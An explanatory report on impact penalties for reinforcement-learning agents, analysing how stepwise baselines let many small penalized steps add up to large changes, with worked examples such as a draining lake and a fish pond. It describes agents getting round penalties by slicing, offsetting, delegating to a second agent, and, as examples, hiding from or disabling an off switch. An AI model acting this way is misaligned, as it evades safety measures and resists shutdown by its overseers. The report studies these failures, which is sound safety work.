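# Salami-slicing under impact penalties: how small penalized steps add up to a large impact

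## What an impact penalty is and what it compares the world with

An impact penalty is an amount subtracted from an AI agent's reward for changing the world relative to some comparison state. Many impact penalties compare the result of each step only with what would have happened had the agent done nothing on that step. This comparison excludes changes the agent has already made, so the agent can transform its surroundings through small changes that each incur only a small penalty. Salami-slicing means reaching a large total change in this way, through steps small enough that each one's penalty is low, zero or outweighed by the reward for taking it.

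### The agent, its reward and the vase

The setting is reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each time step $t$, the world is in a state $s_t$, which describes everything that matters for what happens next. The agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, a number set by the designers' reward function. The world then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, possibly with some randomness. A policy is a rule for picking actions. Later rewards count for less because a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that is 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 now.

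*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) assumes that the agent always has a do-nothing action, or noop, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for that time step. Such an action is easy to provide in a simulated grid, but Victoria Krakovna conceded in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that it is much less clear what doing nothing means in the real world. Doing nothing can also cause harm. If an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car will crash.

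*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example of why designers would want an impact penalty. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designers can add a negative reward for breaking the vase, but the robot could still scratch the furniture or bump into people. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) lists both among the constraints we take for granted when we give a robot such a job. Because nobody can list every such constraint, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests penalizing "change to the environment" in general, or giving the agent a limited budget of impact. It also suggests comparing the future under the agent's policy with the future under a very passive policy, such as standing in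 place.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain why such a crude penalty might work. They split the ideal reward into a part about the task and a part about how to behave in the environment whatever the task is. Designers can usually anticipate what matters for the task, but they are likely to make mistakes in the second part, because it has to cover everything else that could go wrong. People have already arranged most environments to suit themselves, so a penalty on large changes roughly approximates the second part.

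### The penalty formula

Krakovna and colleagues give the agent the following total reward at each step:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the state that the agent's action led to, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline, the state it is compared with to measure the agent's impact. The deviation measure $d$ expresses the difference between the two as a number. The penalty weight $\beta$ (other papers write $\lambda$) sets how heavily impact counts against task reward. Designers can choose the baseline, the deviation measure and the weight separately, and most proposed impact penalties fit this form.

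Krakovna and colleagues use the example of making an omelette to explain why impact should be penalized rather than banned. Breaking eggs is as irreversible as breaking a vase, so a rule that the agent must never make the starting state unreachable would forbid omelettes, however much someone wanted one. Under a penalty, the agent can still make the omelette if the task reward is large enough to outweigh the impact.

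The agent's choice then depends on the penalty's weight, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the reward is 10 for the short path, which breaks a vase, 9 for the detour, and 50 for making an omelette. Breaking the vase or the eggs is a deviation of 0.2, penalized once. At a weight of 10, the short path scores 10 − 2 = 8, so the agent takes the detour, but the omelette scores 48, so the agent still cooks. At a weight of 1, the short path scores 9.8, so the agent takes it and breaks the vase. At a weight of 300, the omelette scores 50 − 60 = −10, so the agent doesn't cook.

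In practice, designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues point out that this can fail because lowering the weight by a fixed step may take the agent straight from doing nothing to behaving unsafely.

### Three baselines

The starting-state baseline is the state of the world when the agent was switched on, $s'_t = s_0$. It is the natural first choice, and older methods for keeping an agent's actions reversible used it.

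The initial-inaction baseline is the world as it would be now had the agent never acted. Krakovna and colleagues write it $s_t^{(0)}$ and call it simply the inaction baseline. To compute it, one starts from $s_0$ and simulates $t$ steps of noop. (Some authors prefer to imagine that nobody ever deployed the agent. This is slightly different, since the mere presence of an idle robot can affect what people do.)

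The stepwise baseline, $s_t^{(t-1)}$, is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing on its latest step only. To compute it, one simulates a single noop from the actual previous state $s_{t-1}$, which includes the effects of all the agent's earlier actions. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced this baseline in *Conservative Agency*.

A made-up example illustrates all three. A yard holds ten crates. On every step, a worker carries one away, whatever the robot does, and the robot removes another.

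| Crates in the yard | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual world | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Starting-state baseline | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Initial-inaction baseline | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Stepwise baseline | – | 9 | 7 | 5 |

At step 3 the yard has six fewer crates than it started with. If the deviation measure just counts missing crates, the starting-state baseline gives a deviation of 6, which includes the three the worker took. The initial-inaction baseline gives 3, the number the robot took. The stepwise baseline gives 1, because it starts from the six crates still in the yard after step 2, a count that already reflects the robot's earlier removals.

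Turner and colleagues interpret each baseline as an assumption about what reflects human preferences. The starting-state baseline assumes that the world was in good order when the agent found it. The initial-inaction baseline assumes that the processes already running, including the worker, can be trusted. The stepwise baseline also assumes that people and processes keep readjusting to whatever the agent has done.

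### Two ways to measure the difference

Counting crates works only if someone has decided that crates are what matters. Krakovna and colleagues wanted a measure that needs no such list, and they built it on reachability. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor for reachability. At $\gamma_r = 1$ this is just the best available chance of ever getting there. Below 1, a state that takes longer to reach counts as less reachable. So a vase that the agent could break and then mend still registers as a loss: if the repair takes 20 steps and $\gamma_r = 0.99$, the reachability of an intact vase falls from 1 to about 0.82 (own arithmetic).

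The obvious penalty would charge the agent for the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state, $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$. Its flaw is that any irreversible act brings the maximum charge of 1, so that an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing more for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability avoids this by looking at every state the agent might want to reach, and averaging the losses:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

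where $|S|$ is the number of states. An invented example with four states:

- Reachability from the baseline is 1, 1, 1 and 0; from the actual state it is 1, 0, 0 and 1.
- The deviation is (0 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.5.

The agent has gained access to the fourth state, and the formula ignores the gain. It doesn't cancel either of the losses.

Attainable utility replaces "which states can the agent still get to?" with "how well could the agent do?" It is the most reward an agent could obtain from a state for a given goal if it pursued that goal optimally. An essay by Alexander Turner, *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), offers a comparison with money: ordinary utility is like the dollars a person has, and attainable utility is like the additional dollars that person could get within a year by acting as well as possible. For a set $\mathcal{R}$ of reward functions, each standing for one goal,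 the measure is

$$d_{AU}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \big|V_r(s'_t) - V_r(s_t)\big|$$

where $V_r(s)$ is the attainable utility of state $s$ for goal $r$. With two goals, again with invented numbers:

- Attainable utility from the baseline is 10 and 4; from the actual state it is 7 and 9.
- The deviation is (3 + 5) / 2 = 4.

The attainable-utility difference counts gains as well as losses, so here it penalizes the gain of 5 more than the loss of 3. Relative reachability counts only losses.

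Turner and colleagues penalize gains in an agent's capability as well as losses, and they defend this choice with the example of a factory robot whose operators are about to shut it down. If the robot hides, it can achieve more than it could when switched off, so its attainable utility rises compared with doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. But as Krakovna and colleagues note, penalizing every difference makes it harder for the agent to make changes that people want. The choice between penalizing all differences and penalizing only losses is independent of the choice of measure, since relative reachability can also use absolute differences and attainable utility can also count only losses.

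The goals in $\mathcal{R}$ need not include the one the designers have in mind. Turner and colleagues generated their goals at random, reasoning that an action that ruins the agent's ability to achieve many unrelated goals will probably ruin its ability to achieve the intended one too. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalizes changes in the agent's attainable utility, usually measured against a stepwise baseline.

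### Delayed effects and inaction rollouts

Comparing only the current state with a baseline state misses delayed harm. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. Just after the drop, the vase is still whole. By the time it hits the ground, the stepwise baseline starts from a state in which the vase is already falling, so the vase breaks in the baseline too and the deviation is zero. The usual remedy is to compare inaction rollouts, which are simulated futures in which the agent does nothing from a given state onward. One rollout starts from the actual state and the other from the baseline state. Right after the drop, the vase breaks in the first rollout but not in the second, so the agent is penalized as soon as it lets go.

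Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later step, which is simple but leaves out anything that happens after that step. Krakovna and colleagues, in the 2019 revision of their paper on relative reachability, instead take a weighted average over the whole rollout, giving the state $k$ steps ahead a weight of $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$. Suppose an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt. It could still rescue the vase in the first two states of the rollout, but the vase is broken in every state after that. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the average reachability of an intact vase is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19, compared with 1 in the baseline rollout. The loss is 0.81 (own arithmetic), whereas comparing only the two present states would have shown no loss.

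With attainable utility, the gap can be far larger. Turner and colleagues consider an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two time steps, and a single goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the agent is still running. Disabling the switch at once makes $1/(1-\gamma)$ attainable. Doing nothing for one step makes $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ attainable, because attainable utility assumes optimal pursuit of the goal, and an optimal agent would disable the switch on the next step. The difference is 1. The difference from an agent that is actually shut down is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at Turner and colleagues' default discount factor of 0.996.

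A rollout may also show an accident that the agent would easily have avoided, because it simulates a future in which the agent takes its action and then does nothing. Lindner and colleagues observe that an agent that jumps, for example, cannot plan its landing.

### Why researchers adopted the stepwise baseline

Turner's 2018 essay describes a plan of three actions: open a door, cross the room, sit down. The first penalty compares doing nothing for three steps with opening the door and then doing nothing. The second compares that door-opening future with one in which the agent also crosses the room and then does nothing. The third compares the room-crossing future with one in which the agent also sits down. Each action adds one comparison, and opening the door is penalized only once.

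Under the initial-inaction baseline, an agent may be penalized repeatedly for the same act. Turner and colleagues imagine a robot that earns a reward for saving wrongly discarded items from disposal. It rescues a vase, and as long as the vase stays whole, the world differs from the one in which the robot never acted, so the penalty recurs on every step. The robot can end the penalty by throwing the vase away. This is an example of offsetting, which means cancelling the effects of one's own earlier actions to lower the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues argue that under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for each transition when it collects the reward for it, so it cannot lower the penalty by undoing the transition later.

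The stepwise baseline also leaves other people's actions out of the penalty. The worker in the yard takes a crate whether or not the robot acts on that step, so the crate is missing from both sides of the comparison. The starting-state baseline would penalize the robot for the missing crate, and the robot could lower its penalty by getting in the worker's way (interference). The initial-inaction baseline also leaves out whatever the worker would have done anyway, but it handles reactions differently. If the worker sees the space that the robot has cleared and fills it with timber, the timber is absent from the world in which the robot never acted, so it keeps counting as the robot's impact. The stepwise baseline takes the timber as given once it is there. It also never penalizes an agent that does nothing.

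For these reasons, Krakovna and colleagues switched from the initial-inaction baseline in the 2018 version of their paper to the stepwise baseline in the 2019 revision. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues recommended the initial-inaction baseline after all, because an agent should undo some of the effects it causes on the way to its goal.

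## How a baseline that resets each step lets change build up

Researchers still use the stepwise baseline despite that recommendation. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), a paper on agents that imagine the consequences of their actions before they act, adopts it for two of the reasons that Turner and colleagues gave. The stepwise baseline penalizes the effects of each action only once, and it doesn't penalize an agent for doing nothing. Both properties come from recomputing the comparison state on every step. But this also means that everything the agent has already changed is in both of the states compared at the next step, so it cancels out.

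### Three quantities that can come apart

Suppose an agent acts for $T$ steps. Under the stepwise baseline, the step that leads to state $s_t$ costs it

$$p_t = \beta \cdot d\big(s_t; s_t^{(t-1)}\big)$$

By the end, three numbers describe its impact:

- The largest single-step penalty, $\max_t p_t$, is the most the agent paid on any one step.
- The sum of penalties, $\sum_t p_t$, is what it paid altogether, leaving discounting aside.
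- The cumulative drift is the distance between the final state and a fixed point of comparison. Measured from the state in which the agent set out, it is $d(s_T; s_0)$. Measured from the state the world would have reached without any action by the agent, it is $d(s_T; s_T^{(0)})$.

Salami-slicing is a course of action that ends in a large cumulative drift even though each step's penalty $p_t$ was small, zero, or less than the reward the step brought in. The designers have to judge how much drift counts as large. The agent's objective includes the sum of the penalties, but not the largest single-step penalty or the drift. The drift affects the people who live with the result, but a supervisor who reviews unusually impactful actions would be looking at the largest single-step penalty.

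A large total penalty doesn't imply a large drift from the starting state. If a robot carries a crate across a yard and back fifty times, with a deviation of 1 per crossing, its penalties add up to $100\beta$, but the yard ends up as it began. In salami-slicing, the steps all go in the same direction, so the drift builds up. The penalties needn't understate this drift. If the deviation measure is an ordinary distance and nothing else changes the environment, the triangle inequality ensures that the total penalty is at least $\beta$ times the drift. Even so, each step may bring more reward than its penalty takes away, in which case the agent still takes it.

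The term salami-slicing comes from outside the field and means using many small actions to reach a result that would be hard or unlawful to reach all at once. Papers on impact penalties rarely, if ever, use it. The economist Alfred Kahn described a similar pattern in 1966 as the tyranny of small decisions, after Ithaca in New York State lost its passenger trains. Travellers had gone by car, bus or plane whenever that was convenient. No single trip threatened the railway's survival, but together they left it short of revenue. In a sum-threshold attack, a term from online discussions of AI risk, someone spreads an influence over so many channels that none carries enough to attract notice. The nearest parallel to the stepwise baseline is probably in fisheries science, where Daniel Pauly described experts who judged depleted stocks against the stocks at the start of their own careers. An agent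 under a stepwise baseline can salami-slice without intending to hide anything, because each small step earns more reward than it loses to the penalty.

### A lake that does not refill

In an invented example, a lake holds 100 units of water and does not refill. The agent can take at most one unit per step and earns a reward of 1 for each unit it delivers. The deviation measure is the difference in units, the penalty weight is 0.5 per unit, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

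On the first step, the agent takes one unit from the lake, leaving 99. If it had done nothing, the lake would still hold 100, so the deviation is 1, the penalty is 0.5 and the agent gains a net 0.5. On the second step, the lake falls to 98. The stepwise baseline is now 99, so the deviation is again 1 and the agent again gains a net 0.5. This repeats until the lake is empty. By then the agent has received 100 in reward and 50 in penalties, and stopping at any earlier step would have lowered its total.

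| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 50 | Step 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units missing from the lake | 1 | 2 | 50 | 100 | – |
| Penalty, stepwise baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Penalty, starting-state baseline | 0.5 | 1 | 25 | 50 | 2,525 |

The largest single-step penalty is 0.5, the sum is 50, and the cumulative drift is the whole lake.

Under the starting-state baseline, the agent incurs a penalty on every step for all the units missing at that point. Emptying the lake therefore brings a total penalty of 0.5 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 0.5 × 5,050 = 2,525, for a reward of 100. If the episode ends after step 100, the agent does best by taking only one unit, on the last step, for a penalty of 0.5 and a reward of 1. A unit taken on step 99 would be penalized twice, which would cancel its reward. The initial-inaction baseline gives the same figures here, since an untouched lake would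 stay at 100.

### A price paid once and a charge that keeps running

Under the stepwise penalty, the agent loses 0.5 when it takes a unit and nothing afterwards for keeping the lake low. Under either fixed baseline, the agent loses 0.5 at every step for each unit that is still missing.

Under the starting-state baseline, the penalty for each unit recurs every step, so its total depends on how long it continues. If the episode never ends and the discount factor is 0.99, a penalty of 0.5 per step has a discounted total of 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50, a hundred times the one-time penalty under the baseline that resets each step. But a designer could cancel that difference by cutting the starting-state weight from 0.5 to 0.005. The discounted total per unit would then be 0.5, and the agent would empty the lake under that baseline too. So the gap between the two baselines' totals for emptying the lake,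 50 and 2,525, partly reflects using the same weight for a one-time penalty and a recurring one.

An agent penalized at every step while the water is missing can stop the penalty by putting the water back, but an agent penalized only once, when it takes the water, gains nothing by putting it back. Changing the penalty's weight does not remove this difference.

Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that opens the front door of a house on its way to the shops. If the door stays open, the wind can knock over a vase inside. With inaction rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it later closes the door and saves the vase. The penalty therefore gives it no reason to close the door. The same feature stops the robot in the vase-rescue example from throwing the vase away after rescuing it.

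### No ceiling on the total

If the agent gets a reward of $r$ and a penalty of $\beta$ for each unit, taking $n$ units gives it a total of $n(r - \beta)$. This is linear in $n$, so the best amount to take is everything or nothing. With $r = 1$ and a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.5$, the agent would empty a lake whether it held a hundred units or a million. At any weight above 1 it takes nothing, even if the designers would have been happy for it to take the first twenty units. At a weight of exactly 1, it is indifferent to how much it takes.

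Something other than the penalty may stop the agent partway. Suppose the customers need only 30 units, and the reward for each further unit falls to 0.4. The agent then stops at 30 because demand has run out, and it would stop there however full or empty the lake was.

The penalty can also stop the agent if one step does unusual damage. Suppose the lake has fish, which die when the water falls below 30 units, and the deviation measure counts their loss as a further 40 units. The step from 30 units to 29 then earns a reward of 1 but carries a penalty of 0.5 × 41 = 20.5. Taking the remaining 29 units would add a net reward of only 29 × 0.5 = 14.5, so the agent does better to stop at 30. If the fish instead die off gradually, with each unit of water taken adding 0.4 to the deviation, every step earns 1 and carries a penalty of 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7, so the agent empties the lake. In both cases, the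 total harm to the fish is 40 and the total penalty for emptying the lake is 70. (These calculations are this report's own.) A stepwise penalty can thus prevent a sudden loss, provided that the deviation measure covers whatever is lost, but still allow a gradual loss of the same size.

Whether this matters depends on whether the world keeps readjusting to what the agent has done, as Turner and colleagues assume for the stepwise baseline. If a town that lives off the lake digs wells as the level falls, a lake at 40 units is a reasonable point from which to judge the next unit. But if the agent takes a unit every second, the lake is gone in under two minutes, before anyone has adjusted. The formula is the same in both cases because it has no term for how long people need to adapt.

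### Paying to repair the damage

Suppose the agent has drained the lake to 40 units and could pour one back. The stepwise baseline is now 40, so restoring a unit is a deviation of 1. A measure that counts all change penalizes this by 0.5, the same as taking a unit, so the agent would turn down a reward of 0.4 for each unit restored. If it emptied the lake and then refilled it, it would incur a penalty of 50 each way, 100 in all, even though the lake ended up as full as it began.

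A penalty on the absolute difference in attainable utility applies both when the agent drains the lake, which lowers its ability to achieve any goal that needs water, and when it refills the lake, which raises that ability again. A measure that counts only losses doesn't penalize the refill. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* penalizes only actions with negative effects. The agent still has no reason to refill the lake, though, because refilling doesn't cancel the earlier penalties. If refilling takes any time or effort away from the task, the agent won't do it.

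Penalizing repair is sometimes appropriate, however. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) point out that reversing a change made long ago can do severe harm, because other people may have made decisions based on it. If families have built houses on the dry lake bed, for example, refilling the lake would flood them. But the stepwise baseline treats a loss from one step ago the same as a loss from ten years ago, because in both cases the comparison starts from the lower level.

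Naiff and Goel also describe a penalty from earlier work that separates paying once from paying for repair. On each step, the agent pays for the increase in its distance from the baseline since the previous step:

$$\gamma\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}) - d(s_t; s'_t)$$

If the baseline is the full lake and there is no discounting, each unit taken adds 1 to the distance and 0.5 to the total penalty, just as under the stepwise baseline. Each unit put back subtracts the same amounts, so the total penalty depends only on the lake's final level. An agent that empties the lake gets a total penalty of 50, and one that empties and refills it gets none. A penalty can therefore count a change only once without also penalizing its repair. But this penalty needs a fixed baseline, so it brings back the incentive to undo useful work. It also doesn't prevent slicing in the lake, because taking a unit still adds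 a penalty of only 0.5 and a reward of 1.

### Delayed effects, delegation and low weights

Salami-slicing is easily confused with a delayed effect, in which a single action does harm later, as with the vase dropped from a high-rise building. A commenter on the essay *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* noted that the stepwise comparison can miss an agent's influence on people in the same way. Inaction rollouts are the remedy for delayed effects.

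Using rollouts does not change the penalty in the lake example. In the rollout that follows the agent taking the first unit, the lake stays at 99. In the baseline rollout, it stays at 100. The difference is 1 at every point, so the weighted average is 1 and the penalty is still 0.5. Each rollout is computed as if the agent will do nothing from then on, so the penalty leaves out the 99 units that the agent is about to take.

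One could instead compare a whole stretch of planned behaviour with doing nothing for the same stretch. Naiff and Goel observe that this amounts to a short initial-inaction baseline that restarts with each plan. If the stretch is ten steps long, the first comparison is between a lake at 90 and a lake at 100, a deviation of 10. The agent then has some incentive to undo its own effects within the stretch, but effects that appear after it ends are not penalized. Naiff and Goel think some short-term incentive to undo effects may be desirable, since a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries ought to close it. But the next ten steps start from a lake at 90, so the agent can still salami-slice, using larger slices.

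An agent can also cause a large change by delegating. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* considers an agent that builds a second agent and does nothing from then on. In a deterministic world, the first agent's penalty is zero on every later step, because the actual state is the same as the stepwise baseline. The second agent can go on maximizing reward, unrestricted by the penalty. The first agent may therefore be penalized only for the handover, rather than for every step as in salami-slicing.

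In the comments on that essay, Krakovna replied that this is really a problem of delayed effects, and that a stepwise baseline without rollouts fails to penalize any of those. The lake bears her out where the measure counts water. Suppose the agent builds a pump that removes one unit on each of the following 100 steps, and that building it has no other impact. Without rollouts, the agent pays nothing at all. With rollouts weighted by $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$ and a discount factor of 0.99, the average deviation is

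$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (1-\gamma)\gamma^k \min(k, 100) = \sum_{j=1}^{100} \gamma^j \approx 62.8$$

The agent is penalized by half of this, about 31.4, when it builds the pump. If it had taken the same units itself on the same steps, the discounted penalties would also have totaled about 31.4 (own arithmetic). So rollouts remove the advantage of delegating here, but they don't change the advantage of slicing.

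This depends on measuring the water itself. Attainable utility measures what the agent could achieve, and a second agent's abilities need not show up in it. Naiff and Goel report that, according to earlier work, building a second agent doesn't get round a penalty on losing abilities but can get round a penalty on gaining them. In the exchange below the essay, Krakovna suggested choosing the goals in the measure so that any second agent would achieve at least one of them. The objection was that the penalty for building the second agent would also have to be larger than the penalty for the alternatives, and that a capable second agent with fine control over its effects might be among the options with the lowest penalties.

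The last thing salami-slicing can be confused with is the effect of a penalty weight that is too low, where the agent does the damage in a single act. This happened at the weight of 1, when the agent took the short path and broke the vase. It also happened in one of Turner and colleagues' small grid worlds, where the agent can reach its goal faster by pushing a crate into a corner, which can't be undone. At low weights, the agent did this. If the weight is too high, the agent never finishes the task. Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the total utility that would be attainable after doing nothing, and reaching the goal ends the episode, after which nothing is attainable. Finishing therefore incurs a penalty of exactly the weight $\lambda$ and earns a reward of 1, so the agent never finishes when $\lambda$ is above 1. At some weights in between, the agent reached the goal without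 pushing the crate into the corner.

Such a middle range does not always exist. Lindner and colleagues describe environments so sensitive that almost any movement leads to a very different state. Ordinary actions there incur a high penalty, and if a designer lowers the weight enough for the agent to move, the penalty may no longer prevent serious side effects. This happens because the deviation measure doesn't distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones.

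In the lake example, the measure is accurate and each unit taken is a small, well-defined loss. Still, no penalty weight makes the agent take twenty units and leave eighty, because the twenty-first unit is penalized exactly as much as the first. The agent would stop at twenty only if the penalty per unit rose as the lake fell. Squaring the deviation makes it rise if the baseline is the full lake, but under the stepwise baseline the deviation is 1 on every step, so its square is also 1.

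## When splitting a change into small steps saves nothing

Emptying the lake one unit at a time doesn't reduce the agent's total penalty. If it could pump out all 100 units in one step, the deviation would be 100 and the penalty 50, the same as the total over a hundred steps. This is the strongest reply to the worry about salami-slicing, and it applies to much more than the lake example. *Towards a New Impact Measure* makes the point in a remark on action granularity, meaning how finely the designers divide the agent's behaviour into separate actions.

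Turner anticipated the objection that almost any division would make the penalty too lenient. Suppose the designers grade the agent once an hour and find that the penalties look about right. If they switch to grading it every minute, the total penalty can't fall. In Turner's words, the penalty is "monotonically increasing in the action granularity". His one-line argument applies the triangle inequality to each goal separately.

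### A world that stays still

The triangle inequality is the rule that going from one place to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. For a deviation measure $d$ and any three states $x$, $y$ and $z$, it reads

$$d(z; x) \le d(z; y) + d(y; x)$$

Suppose that nothing in the world changes unless the agent changes it. Doing nothing then leaves the previous state as it was, so the stepwise baseline $s_t^{(t-1)}$ is simply $s_{t-1}$, and step $t$ costs the agent $\beta \cdot d(s_t; s_{t-1})$. After two steps, the inequality guarantees that $d(s_2; s_1) + d(s_1; s_0)$ is at least $d(s_2; s_0)$. Adding the third step's deviation, $d(s_3; s_2)$, to both sides and using the inequality again gives a total of at least $d(s_3; s_0)$. Repeating this up to step $T$ gives

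$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \cdot d(s_t; s_{t-1}) \;\ge\; \beta \cdot d(s_T; s_0)$$

The left side is the agent's total penalty, and the right side is the penalty it would receive for making the whole change in one step.

The two main deviation measures obey the triangle inequality (own derivation), though not every measure does. With attainable utility, the change in $V_r$ over two steps is $a + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the changes on each step, and $|a + b|$ is never more than $|a| + |b|$. This holds for each goal, so it also holds for the average over goals. Relative reachability counts only losses, so the inequality to check is $\max(a + b, 0) \le \max(a, 0) + \max(b, 0)$, where $a$ and $b$ are now the losses on the two steps. The right side is at least $a + b$ and at least 0, so the inequality holds. Relative reachability isn't symmetric, since breaking a vase is a loss and mending it is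 not, but the proof doesn't need symmetry because it always compares a later state with an earlier one.

Krakovna and colleagues write both measures as a weighted sum of $f(V_x(s') - V_x(s))$ over sources $x$ of value, for some function $f$. The argument works for any $f$ with $f(a + b) \le f(a) + f(b)$, which rules out squaring.

In the earlier example with two goals, attainable utility went from 10 and 4 to 7 and 9, a deviation of 4. The table compares three ways of making that change (own arithmetic).

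| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum of deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One jump | 10, 4 | 7, 9 | – | – | 4 |
| Three direct steps | 10, 4 | 9, 6 | 8, 7 | 7, 9 | 1.5 + 1 + 1.5 = 4 |
| Three steps with a detour | 10, 4 | 9, 6 | 6, 10 | 7, 9 | 1.5 + 3.5 + 1 = 6 |

On the direct route, attainable utility for each goal moves in only one direction, so the sum equals the drift. On the detour, the agent overshoots by 1 on each goal and comes back, and the penalty counts the overshoot in both directions. Turner's essay includes a short proof that no later action can lower the sum, because adding absolute values never makes a total smaller. If the measure counts only losses, the three totals are 1.5, 1.5 and 2.5.

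Turner claims that finer steps can only raise the penalty, but they can also leave it unchanged. Finer grading raises the penalty for wandering. In salami-slicing, the steps all go the same way, so the sum is the same however finely the agent or the designers divide the change.

Relative reachability gives a similar result in an example by Krakovna and colleagues, where an agent can break either of two vases. Each vase is either intact or broken, so there are four states. With undiscounted reachability, they calculate that breaking one vase is a deviation of 1/2, because the agent can no longer reach the two states in which that vase is intact. Breaking the other vase adds 1/4. Breaking both at once makes three of the four states unreachable, which is the same total deviation of 3/4, so the agent saves nothing by breaking them separately (own arithmetic for the second vase and the total).

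The cruder unreachability measure, $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$, penalizes slicing more than a single act. Under the stepwise baseline, an agent that breaks a hundred vases one at a time incurs a deviation of 1 for each, for a total of 100. Breaking them all in one step incurs a deviation of only 1 (own arithmetic), so the agent has a reason to do its damage all at once.

### A world that moves by itself

Most environments change while the agent does nothing, so the stepwise baseline is no longer the previous state. The argument can still work if every comparison looks ahead to the same final date. Let $s_T^{(t)}$ be the state at time $T$ if the agent acts for the first $t$ steps and then does nothing until $T$. The penalty for step $t$ compares stopping after that step with stopping just before it:

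$$p_t = \beta \cdot d\big(s_T^{(t)}; s_T^{(t-1)}\big)$$

Turner's plan to open a door, cross the room and sit down has this structure. The future in which the agent opens the door and then stops is the second half of one comparison and the first half of the next. The comparisons therefore form a chain. It begins with $s_T^{(0)}$, the world in which the agent never acted, and ends with $s_T^{(T)}$, which is the actual state $s_T$. Applying the triangle inequality along the chain gives

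$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t \;\ge\; \beta \cdot d\big(s_T; s_T^{(0)}\big)$$

The right side is the weight times the drift from the initial-inaction outcome. So although each penalty measures the effect of only one action, together they cover the full difference between acting throughout and never acting.

In an invented example, a pond starts with 10 fish, and the number of fish in it doubles each season. The agent takes out one fish at the start of each of three seasons, and deviation is measured in number of fish.

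| Agent stops fishing after | Never starts | Season 1 | Season 2 | Season 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish at the end of season 3 | 80 | 72 | 68 | 66 |

The three comparisons give deviations of 8, 4 and 2, which add up to 14, the gap between 80 and 66 (own arithmetic). The first fish accounts for the largest deviation because it would have had the most descendants by the final date.

Turner's essay also suggests measuring an immediate difference in attainable utility alongside this long-term one and using whichever is larger. The immediate difference catches effects that fade before the plan ends, such as a temporary improvement to the agent itself. The larger difference is never less than the long-term one, so the sum is still at least as large as the drift.

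When outcomes are partly random, the agent sees how each step turned out before it takes the next, so each comparison starts from a slightly different forecast than the one that ended the previous comparison. If the agent's forecasts are right on average, these differences cancel out in expectation. The expected total penalty is then at least $\beta$ times the difference between the attainable utility expected with the agent's actions and without them, averaged over goals (own derivation). The total in any single run can be lower than this.

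### Where the chain breaks

Now suppose the agent in the fish pond example looks ahead only to the end of the current season. It compares 18 fish with 20, then 34 with 36, then 66 with 68. Each deviation is 2 and the sum is 6, less than half the drift of 14.

No comparison measures how the agent's impact grows between one comparison and the next. The first comparison ends with 18 fish at the end of season 1, and the second begins with 36 fish in the same pond at the end of season 2. Over that season, the gap of 2 fish that the agent has already been penalized for grows to 4, since an untouched pond would now hold 40. In a static world, doing nothing leaves each state as it is, so each comparison starts where the previous one ended and no growth is missed.

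As long as two states never move further apart when the agent leaves both alone, one-step comparisons add up to at least the total drift, even if both states keep changing (own derivation). In the yard, a crate that the robot has removed stays one missing crate while the worker carries on, so three one-step deviations of 1 add up to the total of 3. On a lawn that recovers from being walked on, one-step comparisons overstate the lasting effect. They understate it for fish, fires, infections and anything else where a small difference grows on its own. The vase dropped from a high-rise building is an extreme case.

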